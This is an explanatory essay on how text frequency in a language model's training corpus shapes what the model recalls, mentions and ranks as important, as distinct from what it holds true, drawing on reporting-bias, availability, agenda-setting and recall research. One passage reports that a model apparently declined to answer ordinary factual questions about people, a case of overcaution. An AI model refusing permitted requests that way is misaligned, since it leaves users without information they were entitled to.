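# How training-text frequency shapes what language models treat as important, as distinct from what they hold true

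## Frequency, fame, importance and truth in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, called the training corpus, which includes web pages, books, news articles and reference works. Some people, products and events appear in the corpus millions of times, and others only a few times. These frequencies affect which facts a model can recall, which the next section covers. They may also affect what a model mentions first, recommends, ranks highly or calls newsworthy, even in a model that makes no factual mistakes.

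Ordinary speech conflates several notions that need separate names. *Exposure*, or corpus frequency, is the number of times the training text mentions a thing. *Popularity* is the attention people pay to it in the world, which researchers usually measure by page views or searches. *Importance* is how much it matters by a stated measure, such as deaths, people affected or scientific effect; without a stated measure, claims about importance are too vague to test. *Salience* is how readily a model mentions or selects a thing, whether or not the accompanying statements are true. *Truth* is a property of those individual statements. *Newsworthiness* is an editor's judgment that something deserves coverage, which depends on timeliness and controversy as well as impact and so need not match importance.

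### Two invented events

Suppose that in a single year event A kills 10,000 people and gets 500 articles, while event B kills 100 people and gets 50,000 articles. Measured by deaths, A is 100 times as important as B, but B gets 100 times as much exposure. Either event could be the more popular one. For example, A would be more popular despite its lower exposure if millions of people near it searched for news of it in languages that the corpus hardly includes.

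A model answering from *parametric memory* relies on its weights alone, without search or documents. Such a model might say that 10,000 people died in A and 100 in B. When asked for the year's major events, it might still list B first and A fourth, or leave A out. A fact-checker reviewing these answers line by line would find no errors.

Whether the list is still wrong depends on what the user meant by "major". B belongs at the top if the user wanted the events that everyone was talking about. But if the user wanted the deadliest events, the list shows *popularity bias*, a preference for well-known options beyond what the task's criterion justifies. An answer can only be called biased relative to a criterion, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from questions that don't state one.

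### The training objective

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes how developers usually build a language model. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "This is preposterous!" might become six tokens, three of them pieces of "preposterous". At each position, the model takes the tokens so far, called the context, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. The software then computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats across the corpus.

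Many contexts recur, and they do not always continue the same way. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" may follow, each at its own frequency. Grouping the corpus by context makes it plain where counts enter. Let $N(x,w)$ be the number of times token $w$ follows context $x$, let $N(x)$ be the number of times $x$ occurs, let $n$ be the total number of predictions, and let $q(w \mid x)$ be the model's probability. The average loss, called cross-entropy, is

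$$L(q) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{w} N(x,w)\,\log q(w \mid x).$$

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, write the same quantity as a sum over distinct contexts, each weighted by its share of the corpus, $N(x)/n$. Writing $p(w \mid x)$ for the relative frequency $N(x,w)/N(x)$, the sum becomes

$$L(q) = \sum_{x}\frac{N(x)}{n}\Big(H(p_x) + \mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_x)\Big).$$

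The term $H$ is the entropy of the continuations. It depends only on the text, so no model can reduce it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so the loss is lowest when $q(w \mid x) = N(x,w)/N(x)$ for every context.

Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, derive the same result with calculus in a study of recommendation systems that use the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. For a single context, they minimize the loss while requiring the probabilities to add up to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = p/\lambda$ for some constant $\lambda$, and the requirement makes $\lambda = 1$, so $q = p$. The best predictor therefore gives each continuation a probability equal to the fraction of the time it followed that context.

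Suppose each event's name is one token, and the phrase "The year's biggest event was" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus, followed by B 990 times and A 10 times, in proportion to their coverage. A model's average loss on the next token is about 0.056 if it gives B a probability of 0.99 and A 0.01, about 0.69 if it gives each 0.5, and about 4.56 if it divides the probability according to deaths, with 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B. Training would therefore move a model that started with the ranking by deaths away from that ranking.

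The formula has no term for how important a mention is or how many people died. A mention in a careful history adds one to a count, just as a mention in a joke does. Developers can remove duplicates or repeat favored sources before training, which changes the counts but not the formula.

The objective, though, depends on how often a continuation follows a given context, not on an event's total mentions. After the words "The deadliest event of the year was", writers may nearly always have put A, even if few of them wrote about it, and a model that minimizes the objective then ranks A first. This dependence on context also explains how a model can have both death tolls right. The objective doesn't determine which of these patterns a loosely worded request for "major events" will call up.

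The exact minimum is an idealization. Most long passages occur only once, so a model has to apply patterns from one context to similar ones. Han and colleagues derive their result by sorting contexts into a finite number of states and assuming a learner flexible enough to fit each state separately. Real training also stops before reaching the minimum. At the minimum, the weight $N(x)/n$ makes no difference because every context has its own correct frequencies, but before that point an error on a rare context adds little to the average loss. Han and colleagues argue that frequent items in their recommenders gain an advantage early in training, and that developers who stop once the average loss has leveled off may leave rare items under-trained. Their argument is theoretical and concerns a simplified system, and it doesn't establish how large the effect is in a language model.

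Some of what a model learns does not depend on counts. Thrampoulidis shows that in a simplified linear model, when two tokens both follow a context, the difference between their scores approaches the logarithm of their frequency ratio, which is log 99 for B and A in the phrase above. The gap between these tokens and those that never follow the context keeps growing during training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis find that this growing part of the scores depends only on which tokens ever follow which contexts, not on how often, and that it sorts words by meaning. In a small artificial corpus, it separated animals from plants. A model could therefore learn from a few hundred articles that A was a disaster, and what kind, while still being more likely to produce B's name because B appears more often.

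The way a model chooses tokens from its probabilities can widen the gap between a common answer and a rarer one. Chang and Bergen list the common methods. Greedy selection always takes the most probable token, so it would choose B every time, whether B had 99% of the probability or only 51%. A narrow lead in the training text can therefore make B the only answer the model gives. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, possibly after an adjustment, and would choose A about once in a hundred tries.

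Developers usually train a model further before release. In supervised fine-tuning, they apply the same loss to examples that people have written or selected, in effect a small second corpus with its own counts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead uses a predicted human preference between whole responses as the reward. If the people comparing responses prefer a list of major events that starts with the deadliest, this training could move A up the list without adding any mentions of it. If they have heard of B but not A, it could just as easily push B further up.

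Evidence from related biases does not settle which is more likely. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that three models chose the first-listed option in opinion questions 77 to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. They classify this as a bias that arises from training such as reinforcement learning on human preferences, but that attribution is a hypothesis because they did not compare the models before and after that training.

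### Why text counts differ from counts in the world

A model that matched the text perfectly would still reproduce the text's omissions. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called the discrepancy between reality and its description in text *reporting bias*. They were writing about programs that extract general knowledge from documents, and they questioned the assumption that people write about things in proportion to how often those things occur.

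Gordon and Van Durme draw their evidence from counts of short phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurs about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. People are described as "late" some fifteen times as often as "on time". An extraction program called Knext produced the statement that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the statement that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. Gordon and Van Durme also compared phrase counts with American transport statistics for 2006, which recorded 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 airplane crashes (counting any event that damaged the plane). The web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The phrases could refer to crashes in any year or country, while the statistics cover only the United States in 2006. A ratio of mentions to crashes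 would therefore be rough, but no plausible correction reverses the pattern. Later sections measure similar gaps between how much coverage something gets and how much harm it does.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the distortion to two habits of communication. People leave out what their listeners already know, such as the fact that a man has two legs. This follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a contribution should be as informative as necessary and no more. People also talk about what is interesting, however rare it is.

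Gordon and Van Durme also hypothesize that the more people value something, the more likely they are to report it, even when it is unsurprising. Accounts of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but seldom the number of chipmunks. A scratch on the arm goes unreported, unusual or not, because it is trivial. If that is right, text is a poor record of how often things happen and a better record of how much people care about them. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that this distortion could be useful. From "John is a person", a reasoning program would do better to infer that John probably has a job than that he has skin cells, and text frequencies favor the inference about the job. However, how much people care about something is not the same as its importance measured by deaths or people affected, and the people who wrote the text in a corpus are not a representative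 sample of humanity.

Text also conveys information that counts of explicit statements miss. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that the speaker expected it to break. A capable model can in principle learn what is normal from such sentences. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM and GPT-3, two very large models of the time, on the typical colors of objects. Earlier work had found that small models amplify reporting bias, but this paper concluded that very large ones could overcome certain types of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reviews similar results and concludes more cautiously that models overcome the bias to some extent but still tend to reflect their corpora. A model can use indirect evidence to work out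 the right answer about an object's typical color, but there is often no right answer about whether something is "major".

### Recall and attention in people

Psychologists studied a version of this problem in people long before language models existed. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often estimate how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind, which they called the *availability heuristic*. This generally works because frequent things are easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency affects recall. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often in the first or third position of English words, and 105 chose the first position for most of the letters. All five are more common in the third position, but it is easier to search for words by their first letter.

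In another of their experiments, on fame, people listened to a recording of 39 names, for instance 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, each name read once. Those asked to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Of the 99 people asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. They had heard slightly fewer famous names than less famous ones, so the error came from fame they already knew about before the experiment.

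The parallel with language models is suggestive but loose. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects misjudged frequency because they relied on ease of recall, whereas the worry about models is that they treat what is frequent as important. Models might also pick up human mental shortcuts from their training text, which Huang and colleagues point out is full of them.

Research on the news media is more relevant, because it concerns importance itself. The political scientist Bernard Cohen observed in 1963 that the press is much more successful at telling people what to think about than what to think. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount of information in a news story and the story's position. In Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, the issues that voters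 named as most important closely matched those emphasized in the previous month's news coverage. This influence of coverage on public priorities is called *agenda-setting*.

McCombs counts more than 300 studies in a later overview, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*. Most of them compare how the media and the public rank issues, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the great majority of these comparisons, the correlation is 0.5 or higher. The correlation alone doesn't show that coverage caused the concern, since a real rise in unemployment would increase both coverage of unemployment and concern about it. In experiments that tested the effect of coverage directly, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed people television news that dwelt on particular issues, such as defense or inflation. Those issues then weighed more heavily in the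 viewers' overall judgment of the president.

The effect also has limits. Despite enormous coverage of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, Americans did not base their judgment of the president's performance on it. McCombs attributes this to people following the media's agenda only where they find the news relevant. The correlation between people's priorities and newspapers' priorities was 0.29 among those with little need for guidance on public affairs and 0.68 among those with a high need. Next-token training includes no such test of relevance, but a model might learn one from what people have written about which events mattered and why, or from later training on human preferences.

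There are three views of how frequency affects what a language model treats as important. The first is that models mistake frequency for importance, so a model treats event B as greater than event A because its training text mentioned B more. The second is that frequency is a fair guide to importance, because people write more about what matters, so a model that relies on it will usually be right. The third is that a model has learned that A was far deadlier and can use that fact when a question calls for it, but answers open questions with the more familiar name.

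## The view that models take exposure for importance

Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) take this view in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, which proposes psychological names for the errors of language models, including the availability heuristic. They write that a model may draw heavily on whatever is most prevalent in its training text, "irrespective of the actual significance of that information".

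On this view, each mention of a thing makes facts about it easier for a model to recall. An open question, such as a request for the year's major events, has many acceptable answers, but a response has room for only a few, so the model gives the ones it recalls most easily. Nothing in next-token training ranks an event higher because it killed more people. A model that worked this way would put event B, with its 50,000 articles, above the far deadlier event A, and it could do so without stating anything false about either.

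The argument is appealing partly because it assumes little. It requires only that models lack an idea of importance strong enough to reorder what they produce most readily, not that they have a mistaken one.

### Frequency and the recall of facts

The claim about recall has the best evidence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to search 2.1 terabytes of training text and count the documents relevant to each question in two sets of factual questions. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. When the researchers checked 300 of the matched documents by hand, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, so the counts are rough. Accuracy still rose clearly with the count. BLOOM-176B, an open model with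 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues considered whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. On one of the question sets, people who had the background text in front of them were, unlike the models, most accurate where relevant documents were fewest. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full corpus and once after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which makes the comparison slightly less clear, but the result is still good evidence that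 the relevant documents caused the model to recall the answers.

In this work, the number of documents that mention a question's subject and answer together predicted whether a model answered correctly. Among questions where the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy was unrelated to the number of documents mentioning either one alone. So a model does not learn a fact about a famous subject just because the subject is mentioned often. Kandpal and colleagues also ranked the questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five corpora collected by different groups. The rankings were nearly the same, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. If exposure does distort what models treat as important, models from different developers probably share much of the distortion, so asking a second model would be a poor check on the first.

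*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found a similar result using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often the web discusses a subject, partly because counting mentions across a whole corpus took a lot of computation. Ten models answered 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, and did better on the popular ones. The correlation between popularity and a correct answer was about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3, because extra size mostly helped with popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right and GPT-3 got 19%.

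Those models are old, and both papers were gloomy about how far larger ones would help with rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, give a more general account of how size and frequency combine. They asked 38 models for scholarly references, more than 8,900 in all, and checked the references automatically. Recall followed an S-shaped curve $\sigma$ in a weighted sum of two logarithms:

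$$\text{recall} \approx \sigma(a\log N + b\log f + c),$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $f$ is how much of the training text concerns the topic, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. On this formula, a topic with a tenth of the coverage needs a model that is larger by some fixed factor to reach the same recall. Near the top of the curve, further coverage adds almost nothing. Size and coverage explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within a single family. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores many concepts on top of one another in the same weights, so that each is a signal against the noise of the rest. Frequent concepts have a stronger signal, and larger models have less noise.

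All of this evidence comes from finished models. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed one model through its training. They chose OLMo-7B because its developers had published both the corpus and checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. They asked each checkpoint for 1,197 facts in 12 languages, such as the capital of France, and counted the documents in the corpus that mention both the subject and the answer.

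After 5,000 or 10,000 training steps, a fact's frequency was only weakly related to whether the model recalled it. By 30,000 steps, when the model had processed about 125 billion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and its probability of correct recall was 0.95, and at 400,000 steps it was still 0.93. The correlation held within each language as well as across them. In English, the model reached about 80% accuracy by 50,000 steps and barely improved afterwards.

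Frequency predicts the recall of single facts less well than a correlation of 0.93 suggests. Liu and colleagues found, for each language, the cutoff in document counts that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not. In English the cutoff was 108 documents, and it sorted 82% of facts correctly. In other languages, accuracy ranged from 60% (Spanish) to 84% (Greek). Many of the errors were rare facts that the model still recalled. There were 384 of these in Catalan and 209 in Arabic, compared with 7 in English.

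Liu and colleagues attribute most of these surprises to English. The model's internal representation of a rare question tended to be closer to that of the English translation when the model answered correctly than when it failed. English helped mainly with names and with relations that have few possible answers, such as continent or religion. Such relations are also the easiest to guess, as *When Not to Trust Language Models* had noted about countries and nationalities, so some of this may not be transfer. The study also examined only one, mostly English model and did not alter its corpus. It did not measure how much an English answer gains from coverage in a smaller language, which is the help that event A would need if most of the reporting on it were local.

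### Traces of frequency inside the model

How often a fact appears in training text affects how a model represents it, as well as whether the model can produce it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two OLMo models and the older GPT-J, using a tool called a *linear relational embedding*.

When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it holds a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for Miles Davis at one of its middle layers. Call it $s$. By the last layer it has computed another vector, $o$, from which it produces the word "trumpet". Many complicated steps lie between the two. A linear relational embedding replaces them all with one simple operation,

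$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every musician. To find them, researchers take a few examples of the relation (eight in this study), compute how the model's output changes with small changes in $s$, and average the results. If the shortcut works, a single rule covers "Miles Davis, trumpet" and "Cat Stevens, guitar" alike.

One way to check the shortcut is to see whether it yields the same word as the full model. Merullo and colleagues preferred to use it in reverse, editing the vector for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar", and to record how often such edits succeed. They did this for 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, and counted how often the subjects and objects of each relation appeared together in the training text. The success of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with that count,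 compared with 0.66 for the frequency of subjects alone and 0.59 for objects alone. Edits worked at least nine times in ten once the pairs in a relation had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo model. It made no difference whether the pairs reached that count early or late in training.

In one exception, the larger OLMo model correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although the star and constellation names in the test appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text and the edits worked only 44% of the time. A model can evidently recall some rare facts in a way that this tool does not capture.

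Merullo and colleagues then worked in the other direction, using a language model to estimate how often terms had appeared in its training text. They fitted a statistical model that predicted these counts from the quality of the linear shortcuts. For the objects of relations left out of the fitting, about 70% of predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. When the method was fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, it came within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 31% for guessing the average. It did barely better than guessing the average at predicting how often a subject and an object appeared together. Some individual errors were very large. The method estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when it started from Prince William's mother and 131 when it started from Prince Harry's, while the true count was 27,094.

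This is suggestive evidence for the view that models take exposure for importance. A trained model carries a rough record of how often its text mentioned things, which it could in principle misuse as a measure of importance. But the researchers read that record with a separate statistical program and did not test whether the model itself uses it in choosing what to put first.

### From recall to open-ended answers

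The next claim is that models answer open questions with whatever they produce most easily. The way models choose words gives this some support. Chang and Bergen describe a common method, nucleus sampling, in which the software keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and draws from those. If the total is 0.95 and B alone has a probability of 0.99, the model never names A, however many times a user asks. Models also tend to give common answers when a question allows several. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that models often gave the most dominant answer to questions with few possible answers, such as "red" when asked for a color. Berberette and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which GPT-3 used "she" when asked to talk about "your nurse" and masculine pronouns when asked about a plastic surgeon, though the questions had not mentioned gender. However,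 these answers show what a model treats as typical, not how it ranks things by importance.

A more direct test would ask a model an open question and record what it mentions. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) do roughly that in *Beyond Questions*, asking models to state everything they can about a subject and comparing the statements with a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. *Precision* is the share of the model's statements that the documents support. *Recall* is the share of the documents' facts that the model mentions. In June 2026 they ran a version with 200 subjects in each of three tiers, sorted by how many statements Wikidata, a public database of facts, holds about them.

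| Model | Measure | Under 20 Wikidata statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.690 | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.472 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.374 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.472 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.434 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.086 |

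DeepSeek V3.2 was more accurate and more complete on well-documented subjects than on less documented ones. GPT-5.4 was more complete on them but slightly less accurate. Llama 4 Scout mentioned about 9% of the facts however well documented the subject was. Each figure comes from a sample of 500 statements, so sampling error alone could move it by about two percentage points either way. Llama's small changes fall within that margin, while DeepSeek's gains are probably real. It would be odd for one of the three models to show no effect if exposure alone determined what models say in open answers.

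The rise in the other two is also weaker evidence than it appears. The prompt stated that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more and a less popular one as few as 5 or 10, which is an instruction to say more about popular subjects. Counting Wikidata statements is also different from counting mentions in training text, although the two counts are probably correlated.

Other results in *Beyond Questions* show how much an open answer depends on things other than memory. At a low level of reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 11 statements per subject and returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects. At a high level, it gave about 23 and returned nothing for 15, and its recall rose from 17% to 31%, though its weights and training data were the same. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski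 suspect that it was declining to talk about people, perhaps because of later safety training, rather than that it knew less about them. Frequency may set what a model is able to say, but how much of that it says, and about whom, depends heavily on later training and on settings.

Even so, the benchmark has models give facts about a named subject. It doesn't test which subjects a model names first, and its scores ignore the order of the statements. The task is similar to the request that started this discussion, for a list of the year's major events, but not the same.

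### The prioritization problem

On this view, nothing corrects a model's tendency to treat frequent information as important. Jackson, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a broad argument of this kind about language models and newsfeed ranking algorithms in *Large AI Models Have a Prioritization Problem*. They argue that any system that condenses a vast body of material into simple outputs has to put some information ahead of the rest, and may neglect crucial information in doing so. They describe two forms of this problem. A system trained for coherence or engagement may favor misleading information over accurate information. A system trained to favor prevalent information will underrepresent the variety of people's voices and reflect the cultures that dominate its training text.

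A preference for misleading information is an error about what is true, so it does not apply to the case of events A and B, where everything the model states is correct. The idea also describes newsfeeds better than it describes next-token training, which does not reward engagement, though later training on human preferences might reward it.

The form concerning prevalence is closer, since the training loss directly rewards matching how often continuations occur. But the harm that Jackson and colleagues describe is again a loss of variety rather than a wrong ranking. A list of major events could draw on the press of forty countries without taking death tolls into account in its ranking. It could also rank events strictly by death toll while describing each one as American newspapers reported it.

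Jackson and colleagues do not think the problem is inevitable. They propose that policymakers change the training material, training objectives, institutional safeguards and messaging around large models. That concession matters for the view in this section, whose weakest claim is that models have no separate signal of importance. The training loss has no term for importance, but a model can still learn from what people have written about which events mattered. Experiments are needed to determine whether it applies what it has learned to a loosely worded question.

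### Tests of the availability heuristic in models

Psychological tests might reveal whether models mistake frequency for importance, the way people mistake ease of recall for frequency. Researchers have run such tests, but to study a different question.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 human biases, with 1,000 test cases per bias. Every case puts the model in the role of a manager and has two versions. To test for the availability heuristic, both versions describe an event, and the model rates the likelihood of an outcome from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. One version also includes a recent example of that outcome. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a rise from 70% to 80% would score 0.125. GPT-4o averaged 0.13, which is small compared with its 0.60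 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number that happens to appear in the question.

Both versions go to the same model, trained on the same text, so the frequencies in that text cannot explain any difference between the answers. The test measures how sensitive the model is to an example in the prompt. It isn't clear that this sensitivity is a mistake, since a manager who hears that a similar project has just failed has some reason to think failure slightly more likely.

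When Huang and colleagues discuss availability in models, they don't separate information that might weigh too much because it is frequent in training text from examples in a prompt that have too much influence on what follows. The first effect depends on the model's weights and the second on the prompt, so a model could easily show one without the other. To test the effect of training frequency, researchers would have to keep the prompt fixed and vary the exposure, either by comparing things that a known corpus mentions more and less often or by changing the text used in further training.

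The human heuristic may also depend on a feeling of ease that models lack. Huang and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment showing that people rely on how easy recall feels, as well as on what they recall. Someone who struggles to think of examples treats that difficulty as information. No one has shown that a language model has access to anything similar. Berberette and colleagues offer the comparison with availability as a metaphor and do not test it.

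### Easier recall is not yet a judgment of importance

Even if all the evidence on recall is right, and things that appear often in training text do dominate a model's answers to open-ended questions, it doesn't follow that the model judges those things to be more important. A person may remember an advertising jingle from childhood word for word and forget the name of the surgeon who operated on them, without believing that the jingle mattered more.

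The evidence on recall also gives this view little support when the events being compared are major ones. Frequency makes the most difference for obscure facts, and a candidate for one of the year's major events is unlikely to be obscure. In English, OLMo-7B usually recalled a fact once about a hundred documents contained it. By that standard, a model would probably know the basic facts about both A, with 500 articles, and B, with 50,000. The hundredfold gap in coverage would then make little difference to whether it could answer questions about them, so there would be little basis for it to misjudge their importance.

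A defender of the view can reply that even if the model can recall both, it recalls B more *easily*. That may be true, but the obvious measure of ease, the probability that the model gives to the right answer, provides little support for it. Merullo and colleagues used this probability, together with the model's accuracy, to predict how often the training text mentioned a term, and within OLMo their predictions were only slightly better than guesswork. However, their questions supplied both a subject and a relation, which leaves few candidates for the answer. Overall frequency has more room to affect the answer to a request for major events, which supplies neither.

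Supporting this view requires evidence about how a model judges importance. Suppose a model gives both death tolls correctly but, when asked which event did more harm to human life, still picks B, the less deadly event that appears more often in training text. Exposure would then have displaced importance in the judgment. If the same model puts B first in an open list but picks A whenever the question is about deaths, exposure has affected only what the model brings up, and the model has not mistaken exposure for importance.

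## The view that frequency is a fair guide to importance

People who take frequency as a fair guide to importance can compare a mention count to a poll. Writers have limited time and choose which events to spend it on. A corpus combines millions of these choices, made by people with different knowledge and concerns, and the total may be a better judgment of importance than any single writer could make. People who hold this view can accept that event B got far more coverage than its death toll warranted, and reply that such cases are exceptions.

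### The recognition heuristic

Psychologists have worked out a version of this argument for people. *Models of Ecological Rationality* (Goldstein and Gigerenzer, 2002) argues that some mental shortcuts work well because of how information is distributed in the world, and it rejects the habit of treating such shortcuts as poor substitutes for proper statistics. Its example is the *recognition heuristic*, by which someone who recognizes only one of two things infers that it has the higher value on whatever is being asked about.

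Researchers asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, which was larger at the time. So did all of the Germans, who knew much less about American cities. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio and took that as a sign that it was smaller.

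How well this works depends on the *recognition validity*,

$$\alpha = \frac{R}{R+W}.$$

Recognition validity is $R/(R+W)$. Among pairs in which a person recognizes exactly one of the two things, $R$ is the number in which the recognized thing has the higher value, and $W$ is the number in which it has the lower value. A validity of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and below 0.5 it would be better to choose the unrecognized thing. For students in Chicago judging the populations of German cities, the validity was about 0.8.

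Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate the consequences with an imaginary French schoolgirl who has to pick the larger city in every possible pair of the 100 largest German cities. She has heard of 50 of them. In 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs she recognizes only one city, and choosing it is right 80% of the time (a recognition validity of 0.8), which gives her 2,000 correct answers. In 1,225 pairs she recognizes both, and what she knows about them makes her right 60% of the time. In the other 1,225 she recognizes neither and guesses. Overall, she gets nearly 68% right. Her older sister is also right 60% of the time when she recognizes both cities, but she has heard of all 100, so she can never use the heuristic and scores only 60%.

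Recognition can only be informative if something connects a city's size to people's memories. Goldstein and Gigerenzer suggest that newspapers do. To check, they counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles from 1985 to 1997 that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The number of articles correlated 0.70 with population. For American cities in the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, the correlation was 0.72. Recognition correlated more strongly with the number of articles than with population. Essen, Dortmund and San Jose, for example, are large cities that got little coverage, and few foreigners had heard of them.

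The heuristic rarely applies to a language model choosing between major events, because both names will have appeared many times in its training text. But the correlation between mentions and the quantity in question is still relevant. If it is around 0.7, as it was for cities, a model could do quite well by choosing the name that appeared more often. Shoppers reason similarly when they assume a well-known brand is good.

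The argument also assumes that better information is missing. In another of the experiments, students learned which of several well-known German cities had no team in the top soccer league, a sign that a city is fairly small. They still chose the recognized city without a team over an unfamiliar one in 92% of cases. This was reasonable because, from what they had learned, the unfamiliar city had only about a 56% chance of being larger, which is weak evidence against a recognition validity of about 0.8. But a death toll is much better evidence about deaths than a soccer team is about population. A model that has learned the death tolls of A and B gains nothing from counting articles if the question is which event was deadlier.

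Exposure can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quantity being judged. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 16 Munich residents once a week for four weeks on the populations of the same American cities. In the last session, when participants had to choose between a city they knew only from the earlier sessions and one that was new to them, they chose the familiar city 74% of the time. Their accuracy on questions repeated from the first week fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. The drop and the sample are both small, but the experiment made the names more familiar without giving anyone new evidence about population.

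### When counts track importance

Whether frequency is a good guide depends on what else affects it. Suppose that importance means deaths, and let $D$ be the number of people an event killed and $M$ the number of times the corpus mentions it. A simple model, using logarithms to base 10, is

$$\log M = \log D + C + \varepsilon.$$

$C$ stands for the other systematic causes of coverage, such as how novel the event is, which languages people near it write in, how wealthy the audience that cares about it is, and whether it has a distinctive name that writers can easily repeat. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise, such as whatever else happened that day.

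For event A, $\log D$ is 4 and $\log M$ is about 2.7, so the other causes and noise add up to −1.3. For event B, $\log D$ is 2 and $\log M$ is 4.7, so they add up to 2.7. The difference of 4 means the other causes and noise raised B's coverage relative to A's by a factor of 10,000, which turned A's hundredfold lead in deaths into a hundredfold lead for B in coverage.

To see how the guide weakens in general, assume that the three terms on the right vary independently and follow normal distributions. The correlation between log mentions and log deaths is then

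$$r = \sqrt{\frac{V_D}{V_D+V_C+V_\varepsilon}},$$

where each $V$ is the variance of one term. If someone picks two events at random, the chance that the one with more mentions is also the deadlier one is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$.

| Variance of other causes and noise, as a multiple of the variance of importance | Correlation | Chance that the more mentioned event is deadlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 85% |
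| 1 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 9 | 0.32 | 60% |

The decline is gradual. Even when the other influences have nine times the variance of importance, the count does better than chance, and it would be sensible to use it if no other evidence were available. The newspaper counts for cities correspond roughly to the second row.

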